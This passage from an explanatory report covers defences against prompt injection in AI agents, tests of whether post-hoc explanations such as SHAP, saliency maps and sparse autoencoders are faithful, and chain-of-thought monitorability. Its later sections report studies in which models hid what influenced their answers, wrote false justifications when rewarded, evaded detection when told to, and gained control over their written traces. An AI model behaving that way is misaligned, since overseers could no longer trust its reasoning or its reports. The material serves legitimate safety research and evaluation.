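| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
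| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used boundary laundering. The extension reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. An ordinary agent looks at the screen again after every click, but a CaMeL planner must never see it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. False images could still mislead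 them, because a fake button can lead an agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a real one. Data policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious website.

### Training a model to ignore injected text

Developers also train models to ignore instructions that arrive in untrusted text. This requires no labels or policies, and the agent can still read and act freely. This training has probably helped, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. But attacks can also fail because the model is too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. That may be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which completed only 28% of the harmless tasks.

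Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. Kolluri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attackers defeated a combination of two trained defences every time.

A persistent attacker can get past even a very good trained defence. If the defence stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 299 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, as with the false letters in the lender's sample. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could need far fewer.

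A correct policy check blocks forbidden payments reliably, no matter how many times they are attempted. It can still fail if the software has a fault or a label is wrong, and it can't improve a misleading summary that the policy allows. Training and policy checks therefore work well together, but an assistant that can empty a bank account shouldn't rely on training alone.

### Fast, smart and secure

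Schneier and Raghavan claim that an AI agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs. A smart and secure one checks everything slowly, because AI can't be trusted to do the checking. A secure and fast one has limited abilities. They also object that using separate models doubles the number of places to attack.

The experiments support part of this claim. CaMeL and FIDES usually complete fewer tasks than unprotected agents, and waiting for a person's approval takes time. But the objection to separate models does not account for how CaMeL uses them. Although an attacker can fool the quarantined model, that model has no tools and cannot change the plan.

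The trade-off also depends on the task. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on simulated websites where the agent had to post a comment or vote for a post while attacks appeared on the page. On the Reddit site with the model o4-mini, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 52.8% of cases but never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed more tasks (63.9% against 36.1%), took about as many steps and never needed approval. Hiding the untrusted text kept it from distracting the planner.

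PRUDENTIA could avoid the trade-off there because it didn't need to read other people's posts to do its job. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent often has to follow a file's contents, so protection reduces its usefulness much more. The main conflict is therefore between security and letting untrusted text determine what the agent does. Better models reduce the loss from clumsy planning, but a policy will still block the actions it is meant to forbid.

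### False content without an instruction

An attacker can mislead a user without giving the system any orders. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarize reviews of two ovens, and the manufacturer of the worse one has filled the page with fake praise. The quarantined model summarizes the reviews accurately, the policy allows the assistant to show her the summary, and Ana buys the worse oven. Labels can show her that the summary comes from an untrusted page, but not which reviews are fake. A policy that blocked all summaries of untrusted pages would prevent the assistant from doing this task.

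Better evidence of where input comes from can help a little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that software could apply looser rules to signed material from a known author, such as the official instructions for a tool. If Miller signed his invoices, the signature check would expose the changed account number, unless the attacker had also stolen his signing key.

CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If Ana copies a false account number into her own request, the system labels the number as trusted and the payment goes through. If data poisoning has given the planning model a backdoor, its plan can include a harmful action from the start.

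## Testing whether an after-the-fact explanation is true to the model

A hospital may find that every readable model misses too many tumours, and a company that builds on a frontier language model has no readable version to switch to. Such teams have to explain an opaque model after it has been trained. Researchers have devised tests to catch explanations that are wrong about the model, but some of the most popular tests are unreliable.

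### How LIME and SHAP explain a refusal

Suppose the lender had chosen the boosted trees instead of the EBM. Its engineers could explain a refusal with LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method from 2016. LIME runs the model on several thousand altered copies of the application and fits a weighted sum to the model's scores, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. It then reports the inputs with the largest weights in the sum as the reasons for the refusal.

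LIME's explanation depends on how far the altered copies stray from the applicant's original record. Suppose the tree model adds a large penalty once card utilization passes 80%, and the applicant is at 70%. If the copies stay within 5 points of her utilization, LIME will show that utilization doesn't matter. If they vary by up to 20 points, utilization may come out as the main reason. Both explanations are accurate for the range they cover, but the applicant wouldn't know which range the lender had used.

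SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players and divides the predicted risk among them.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 |
| Utilization only | 0.20 |
| Missed payments only | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.45 |

The program adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Utilization raises the risk by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second. Missed payments raise it by 0.15 if they come first and by 0.25 if they come second.

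Utilization: (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

Missed payments: (0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.20

The two values add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.45 and 0.10. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations, so the software samples them or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

A Shapley value is easily mistaken for the effect of removing an input. The missed payments have a Shapley value of 0.20, but hiding them would lower this applicant's risk by 0.25, from 0.45 to 0.20. The lender refuses anyone above 0.30, so hiding either input would have changed the decision. The ranking makes the missed payments look like the real obstacle, but either problem alone would have left her below the limit.

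### What "unknown" means

The lender's model needs a value for every input, so the software must fill in any it treats as unknown. It could draw the number of missed payments from all past customers, or only from those with similar utilization. People who use most of their credit limit tend to miss more payments, so the second rule gives a higher risk when only utilization is known. Suppose it raises that risk from 0.20 to 0.30 and leaves the other three figures unchanged.

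Utilization: (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20

Missed payments: (0.15 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15

The main reason is now utilization, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both rules are legitimate. The first describes what the model does with the utilization figure, but it may run the model on unlikely customers. The second avoids unlikely customers, but it attributes to utilization some of the effect of missed payments, which tend to occur alongside it. A lender could pick whichever rule hides an awkward reason.

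One common test is whether the values add up to the change in the prediction. Both sets add up to 0.35, so this test would not distinguish them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes the test and points out that methods designed to add up pass it trivially.

### Saliency maps and the first sanity checks

For images, a common post-hoc explanation is a saliency map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to it would alter the model's output. Researchers at first judged these maps mostly by eye, which favours maps that highlight what a person would look at.

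*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two experiments that are now a standard starting point for testing whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, either everywhere or in one layer at a time, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn what the objects look like. A map that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases.

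Some maps hardly depended on the network or its training data. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that produced them. Adebayo and colleagues compare the effect to edge detection, which finds outlines in any picture without a trained model. A map could therefore show a radiologist a clear outline of a tumour even if the network had never learned to detect tumours.

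These experiments can rule a method out, but passing them proves little. A program that turned the weights into meaningless coloured dots would pass, because changing the weights would change the dots.

### When methods disagree

Two sound methods can disagree even about a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a model calculates 3*a* + *b*, and for one case *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9. A method that measures sensitivity ranks *a* higher, because a small change in *a* has three times the effect of the same change in *b*. A method that multiplies sensitivity by the input's value ranks *b* higher, because *b* contributes 0.9 to the output and *a* only 0.3.

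Researchers often settle such disputes with a deletion test. They replace the pixels that the explanation ranks as most important with filler, such as black or random noise, and measure how quickly the network's confidence in its answer falls. An insertion test starts with an image of pure filler and restores the most important pixels first. For text, the taxonomy describes similar tests that remove the top-ranked words or keep only those words.

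But the choice of filler can decide which explanation method scores best. In the example, replacing an input with 0 changes the output most for *b*, while adding random noise changes it most for *a*. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for linear models in general, zeros favour methods that take the input's value into account, while uniform noise favours methods that measure only sensitivity.

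They then compared more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50, a standard image network. The deletion test ranked the methods very differently depending on the filler, both on ResNet50 and on a newer kind of network. The insertion test gave steadier rankings, but this was because 80% of its score came from images unlike those the network was trained on, so it mostly rewarded methods that moved quickly away from the strange starting image.

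None of the usual fillers both removed the information and left a realistic image. Even when an image was nothing but filler, the network usually classified it as an object with confidence. Picard and colleagues propose generating a filler for each network, which improves this trade-off but does not eliminate it.

Madsen and colleagues define an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict how the model's output changes when someone changes the input, and if the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Sensitivity methods fail the first condition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people care about large ones. Methods that blank out parts of the input fail the second, unless the model was trained on inputs with blanks.

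This test is easier for the lender than for the hospital, because nobody can remove a tumour from an X-ray as cleanly as they can change a number on a loan application. If the lender's engineers change two missed payments to none, the application still looks like thousands of others in the training data, so they can trust the result.

Even a realistic change to an image tests only the network's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a network can reach the same answer for an altered image by a different internal route. An explanation based on the altered image could pass an output test while describing a computation the network never performed on the original.

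### Planting a known answer

None of these tests can check an explanation against a known answer, because nobody knows what the opaque model really relies on. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a feature for a model to learn. The hospital could copy its training data, add a small mark to the corner of every image of a severe case, and train a test network on that copy. If the network's accuracy collapses when engineers erase the marks, it was relying on them, and a faithful saliency map has to highlight the corner. The engineers must run this check before judging the map, because a network may ignore the mark, and the map would then be right to leave it out.

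The lender's engineers can test LIME and SHAP on its EBM, whose mechanism is known. For the applicant in the earlier example, the EBM added 0.9 to the log-odds for utilization, 1.1 for missed payments and 0.2 for the two together. The engineers can compare each method's results with these figures. If a method ranks the contributions wrongly, they have little reason to trust it on boosted trees. Even a method that ranks them correctly could still fail on boosted trees, which are harder to explain because they can combine many inputs at once.

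### Sparse autoencoders

Language models add the problem that a word-by-word explanation leaves out most of the reasoning. Researchers therefore try to explain the model's internal activations. Because superposition makes single neurons hard to read, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

activation ≈ (strength of feature 1 × direction 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction 2) + …

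Training minimizes the error in this sum plus a penalty for using many features. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to a microscope for language models. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most. To check the name, they strengthen or remove the feature inside the original model and see whether the text changes as they would expect from the name.

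The most serious doubts about sparse autoencoders come from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to find them. All four looked successful because they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best found 43%.

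Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained versions that kept either the features' directions or the conditions that activate them at or near random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
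| Detecting a known concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines are not entirely random. In one of them, training can turn each direction away from its random start until the cosine similarity between the two falls to 0.8, so up to 36% of the direction's squared length can come from training. The experiment therefore shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the trained features are the model's own, but not that those features are meaningless.

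Combining two post-hoc methods can still produce explanations that aren't true to the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) gave SHAP scores to 116 autoencoder features and compared them with the effect of strengthening each feature in the language model. The correlation for how much a feature mattered was about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect. SHAP did no better than chance at predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The plain weights of a linear classifier did better on direction, at 0.41.

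### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder lists what is active but not how one feature leads to another. Circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, tries to supply the connections:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a network of sparse features that imitates the model's feed-forward layers.
2. They put it in place of those layers, which gives a more readable replacement model.
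3. For one prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement goes wrong, so that its output matches the original exactly.
4. They draw a graph of how strongly each word, feature and correction influences the others, and remove the weakest parts.
5. They change a feature in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The explanation stops at the corrections, because the graph shows their influence but not where they came from. The table gives results for an 18-layer model with 10 million transcoder features.

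| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The uncorrected replacement's top next word matches the original's | 50% of prompts |
| Influence that travels from prompt to output through features alone | 0.61 |
| Inputs to the graph's parts that come from features or words, weighted by importance | 0.80 |
| Correlation between predicted influence and the effect of removing a feature | 0.72 |

The 50% comes from a deliberately difficult set of prompts that excluded those where the original model was very confident. The 0.61 means that about two fifths of the influence passes through at least one correction. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for the same two graph scores, using a new way to divide features among layers. These scores depend on the model and prompts, so they don't measure progress since 2025 exactly, but a large part of the influence remains unexplained.

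The fifth step tests faithfulness. Because of the corrections, the replacement model gives the right output even if it works differently inside. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator and warns that a graph can be consistent with its replacement model and still mispredict the original. It checks for this by removing the 30 most influential features from the original model, one at a time.

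Some graphs also leave out the step that researchers most want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three answers, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the choice of B to a feature that responds to whatever follows "(B)" and was active on the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the method takes as given which earlier words the attention layers draw on. Another prompt was a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost everything in the relevant part of the graph was a correction, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

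### Reading the words a model could say

The Jacobian lens, a newer method from Anthropic, takes less compute to run and needs no second network (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). For each layer, it calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It uses this average to turn any activation into a ranked list of the words that activation makes the model more likely to say.

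When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also applied the same swap to several questions about one thing, such as a country's capital and language. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

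Combinations of up to about 25 word directions never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but this kind of reasoning depends largely on them. In another test, on 90 questions, the researchers represented the hidden step without using the lens, then split that representation into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering through the word directions.

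One of their experiments shows why the words in the list also need to be tested with a swap. They gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After they swapped it for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so only the first task depended on the word.

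The lens can also miss things. It detects only concepts with a single-token name, its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring it would catch every harmful plan, since a well-practised habit might not involve these words. In an outside analysis, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions whose effects grow and stay coherent as they pass through the network, so a concept's absence from the list is poor evidence that the model isn't using it. They take no position on whether the words form a "global workspace", a term from theories of human consciousness.

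### A test procedure

A team should set its limits before seeing results, then run these checks on the exact model it plans to use, or on a copy if a check requires one. The last row applies to explanations of a network's internal features.

| Check | Procedure | Disqualifying result | What passing does not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize the model | Scramble the weights, or retrain on shuffled answers, and explain the same cases again | The explanations barely change | That the original explanations were right |
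| Vary the method | Use another fill-in rule, a new random sample and a second method | The main reason changes in more cases than the limit allows | That the reason is true, since methods can share a mistake |
| Plant a mechanism | Train a copy with a known cue, confirm that it uses the cue, then explain it | The cue is missing from the top reasons | That the method finds subtler mechanisms |
| Change the input | Give the named input another realistic value and rerun the model | The output moves the wrong way, or no more than for an input picked at random | That no other input mattered, or that the internal route is known |
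| Change the inside | Remove or swap the named feature in the original model, and do the same with random features | The effect is no larger than for random features, or contradicts the explanation | That the explanation covers other prompts or the rest of the computation |

The random comparisons in the last two rows are essential because any large change to a network is likely to alter its output. An effect means little until the team knows how big an effect an arbitrary change would have. For circuits, the team should also predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, because pruning can isolate a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

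Suppose the lender uses SHAP to explain 1,000 of the boosted trees' refusals, once with each fill-in rule, and the main reason changes in 180 of them (18%). If the lender had set a limit of 5%, SHAP fails the second check, and the lender must not tell applicants which reason weighed most. It could still tell an applicant that she would have qualified if she had missed no payments, because that claim doesn't depend on a fill-in rule and the lender can check it with its rerun test for refusal letters.

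## Using a model's written reasoning as an explanation

A language model can also give its reasons in words. Suppose the lender keeps its EBM for the first decision but uses a language model to help with objections. An applicant writes that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. The model reads her letter and her file, recommends whether the loan officer should uphold or overturn the refusal, and writes a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph is clear and mentions her hospital stay, so the officer would like to send it to her. How far the applicant can trust it depends on how the model produced it.

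### Traces, justifications and self-reports

A reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before it gives its recommendation. The model produces each token from the tokens before it, so the trace can affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three models. Without the hints, over 99% of their responses included a certain expected item. With them, the rate fell below 15% for two Qwen models and to about 26% or 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the kind of hint.

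A justification is text that the model writes after its recommendation, for instance when the officer asks "Why?" The model can draw on its earlier calculation, but it can also simply argue for the answer it has already given. If the lender gave the same file and the word "refused" to a different model that had no part in the decision, that model would probably write an equally convincing paragraph.

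A self-report comes from a model trained to describe its own internal states. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they have already worked out by experiment.

| Text | What it can be evidence of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Steps the model may have used to reach its answer | Change the trace, or an input it leaves out, and see whether the answer changes |
| Later justification | An argument that would support the answer | Change the fact it cites and rerun the model |
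| Trained self-report | The model's internal states, if the training carries over to new questions | Compare it with an experiment on those states |

### The hint test

Researchers usually test a trace by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete trace would mention it. The disclosure rate is the share of such cases in which the trace mentions the hint.

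Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They attributed an answer to a supposed expert, or arranged the example questions so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. Those models wrote out their steps because the researchers prompted them to. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering, came later.

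Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models in 2025. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports average disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to follow the hints but, according to Young, disclosed this less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

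Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. Models were least likely to disclose hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%).

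The low rates of 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models, but even the best model in this group left out the hint in one case in ten. More capable models have the problem too. OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions and tested GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model, on them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the opinion shifted the model's answers, while the reasons in its traces looked independent of the opinion.

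### How to score a trace

An applicant would normally see the model's final answer but not its trace. When Young searched traces and final answers for keywords, about 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. A keyword search isn't enough to show this, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it, and a final answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

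*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses a stricter score. A hint counts as "influential" if at least one step uses it as a reason, for example to break a tie. If the user's suggestion of C appears in the trace but the reasoning supports C on its merits, the hint counts only as "mentioned". Such judgments are hard to make reliably. In earlier work, Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

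The hint test can also be too strict. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. A model given the hint "C" may find arguments for C and rely on them. Its trace is incomplete, but the arguments in it did help to produce the answer. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures.

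Chance causes another error, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Suppose the lender tests its objections model by adding a colleague's note to a file: "I'd refuse this one." The model recommends refusal in 20% of runs without the note and 50% with it. At least 30 of every 50 refusals in the second group, or 60%, are therefore due to the note. If the model gives the note as a reason in 45% of those refusals, a fair score is

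0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this correction and caps the score at 1. Without the correction, the lender would expect the model to mention the note even when it would have recommended refusal anyway.

### When the model has to write its steps down

A trace that leaves out a cause can still show an officer what went wrong. Suppose the objections model's trace lists four missed payments, but the applicant's file shows two. The officer can spot and correct the misreading even if the trace omits the colleague's note.

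In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, more than 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes give two reasons why a model's written reasoning may reveal what it is doing (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). Some tasks are too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, and it may tend to write them out even on easier tasks.

The first reason follows from how a transformer works. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and the calculation needs 500 steps in a row. The model then has to write down an intermediate result at least four times. These results appear in the trace, but people may not be able to understand them. Korbak and colleagues expect the results to be understandable by default, because models learn from human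 text.

They don't claim the trace will contain everything relevant. A model could write down the hard part of its reasoning and leave out an improper motive that it doesn't need to reason through. The same objection appears in the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*.

The argument is weak for the lender in any case, because a capable model can probably read a one-page letter, compare it with a short file and recommend a refusal without writing anything first. Its trace on such a task depends on habit, which training can change. The range of tasks that need no writing is also growing. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing a trace. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI cites, suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by the time a person takes to do them, may have increased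 about tenfold.

### What OpenAI measured in Astra

Monitorability is the extent to which an observer, usually a second language model, can infer from a model's trace or actions what the model is doing and why. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* introduces three kinds of test. In the first, researchers add something to influence the model, as in the hint test. In the second, they set problems with only a few possible solutions and ask the observer which one the model used. In the third, they know some property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the observer has to infer it.

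The score is the share of true cases the observer detects multiplied by the share of false cases it dismisses. An observer that detects 80% of true cases and dismisses 90% of false ones scores 0.72. One that raises an alarm every time scores 0, because it dismisses nothing.

OpenAI states in the system card that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models. At most trace lengths, observers who saw only the trace scored lower for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that often leave out the evidence. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others, including the one with patients' opinions.

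Astra did better when observers saw only its actions and final answers. In the patient-opinion test, its answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, although its traces concealed the opinion's influence. A lender that uses Astra should therefore not assume that the trace always reveals more about what influenced a decision than the final answer does.

OpenAI reports that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. Astra's lower monitorability does not contradict that claim, but it makes the claim harder to check. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

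Observers who can read traces generally do much better than those who see only actions, but not always. Exame reports a simulation in which AISI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of them when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also read the full trace. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's published account does not give the number of cases or explain the difference. A plausible story in the trace may have made the violations look acceptable. A loan officer who reads a well-argued paragraph before opening the file could make the same mistake.

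### Design choices that change the trace

Many developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, a grader scores them, and the model becomes more likely to answer in the ways that scored well. If the grader scores only the final answer, training doesn't reward the model for making its trace look good. But suppose a lender uses a grader that also reads the traces and deducts points for any mention of an applicant's district. The model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the district or by using it without mentioning it. The grader can't tell these apart, so training may produce the second behavior.

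Korbak and colleagues warn that the pressure can also be indirect. Training a model to write pleasant answers may change its traces too, because the same weights produce both. They do not entirely rule out grading traces, since doing so might teach a model to reason more safely.

OpenAI's policy is to keep traces away from the automated graders. In the system card, it says it is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind acted on Astra, but it does not guarantee that no grader ever saw a trace. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, examines an earlier lapse in which graders could see traces during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which found no evidence of serious damage to monitorability.

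Keeping graders away from Astra's traces has not been enough to preserve them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models could seldom follow instructions about how to write their traces, such as avoiding a certain word, and described this as reassuring. Six months later, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. An outsider can infer less from a trace's appearance as the model becomes more able to shape it.

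In OpenAI's tests, longer traces generally revealed more, so a developer who rewards short traces to save computing may lose evidence. But in Anthropic's 2025 study, the traces that hid the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it. A model can use a long trace to record its steps or to argue for an answer it took from somewhere else.

Developers can also let a model reason more without writing. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. If the 100-layer model loops four times, it can do 400 consecutive steps instead of 100, and the 500-step calculation needs only one written result instead of four. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this design in Astra. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until nobody can read how a model reasons. OpenAI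 is "quite confident" that design changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but that does not establish how much looping helps Astra work without written reasoning.

Some new designs do not have this effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found a diffusion model about as monitorable as Gemma, its ordinary counterpart, even though the diffusion model wrote shorter traces. One likely reason is that it still worked through the tests in many successive blocks of text, so an observer could read what passed from one block to the next.

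Models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes help models reason without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write in it. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its tests of unreleased models suggest the same trend.

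Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage of training that rewards a trace for carrying information about the model's own output. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it needs no labels, and it uses no observer that the model could learn to fool. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose traces earlier training had made less informative. However, a trace can be informative without being true. If a model based its refusals on the district but wrote "unstable income" before each one, the trace would predict those refusals perfectly.

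### Training a model to describe itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own internals in ordinary language. The questions covered what information a feature carries, how the model's activations affect one another, and how particular input tokens influence the output. The researchers obtained the answers used for training from experiments with existing interpretability methods.

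When trained on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some questions that were not in the training data. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even a much more capable one. The researchers therefore think a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack.

A trained self-report has better support than an ordinary justification because someone has compared similar reports with measurements. But those measurements come from the same methods that the report is meant to supplement, so the model could score well by copying a method's mistakes, as Steerling could with its concept labels. Success on questions about single features or words also doesn't show that the model could explain why it recommended refusing a loan.

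If the model claims that the missed payments decided the matter, the lender can check this with a rerun and needs no self-report.

### What the lender may tell the applicant

If the lender has logged the trace and the model version, it may truthfully tell the applicant, "Our software wrote this text before it recommended refusing your application," but it may not present that text as the reasons for the recommendation. The EU court's judgment in CK's case requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the hint tests show that a fluent trace may omit them.

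The lender may claim that a particular fact mattered if reruns support the claim. One rerun isn't enough, because the model's recommendations vary from run to run. Suppose it recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs on the original file and in 20 of 100 when the engineer removes the two missed payments. The lender can then tell the applicant that the missed payments made a refusal much more likely, whatever the trace contains.

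A factor's absence from a model's written reasoning does little to show that the factor had no influence. If a lender's model never mentions an applicant's district, the lender should not assure her on that basis that the district played no part. To support that claim, an engineer would have to change the district in many files and find no meaningful difference in the recommendations. Even then, the lender could vouch only for the changes it had tested, because other details in a file can reveal where someone lives.

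A justification that a model writes after suggesting a decision can serve as a draft. Suppose a city's benefits office uses a model to summarize claims and suggest decisions. If an official reads the claim, checks the facts, decides for herself and then signs a letter based on the draft, the letter can honestly give her reasons. If she signs whatever the model suggests, the office would be giving an argument that nobody used to make the decision.

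Both organizations should repeat the hint test on their own files whenever the vendor changes the model. A lender that had tested Sol's traces and then switched to Astra could not have predicted from its earlier results that many of the new traces would be shorter or empty.

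## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

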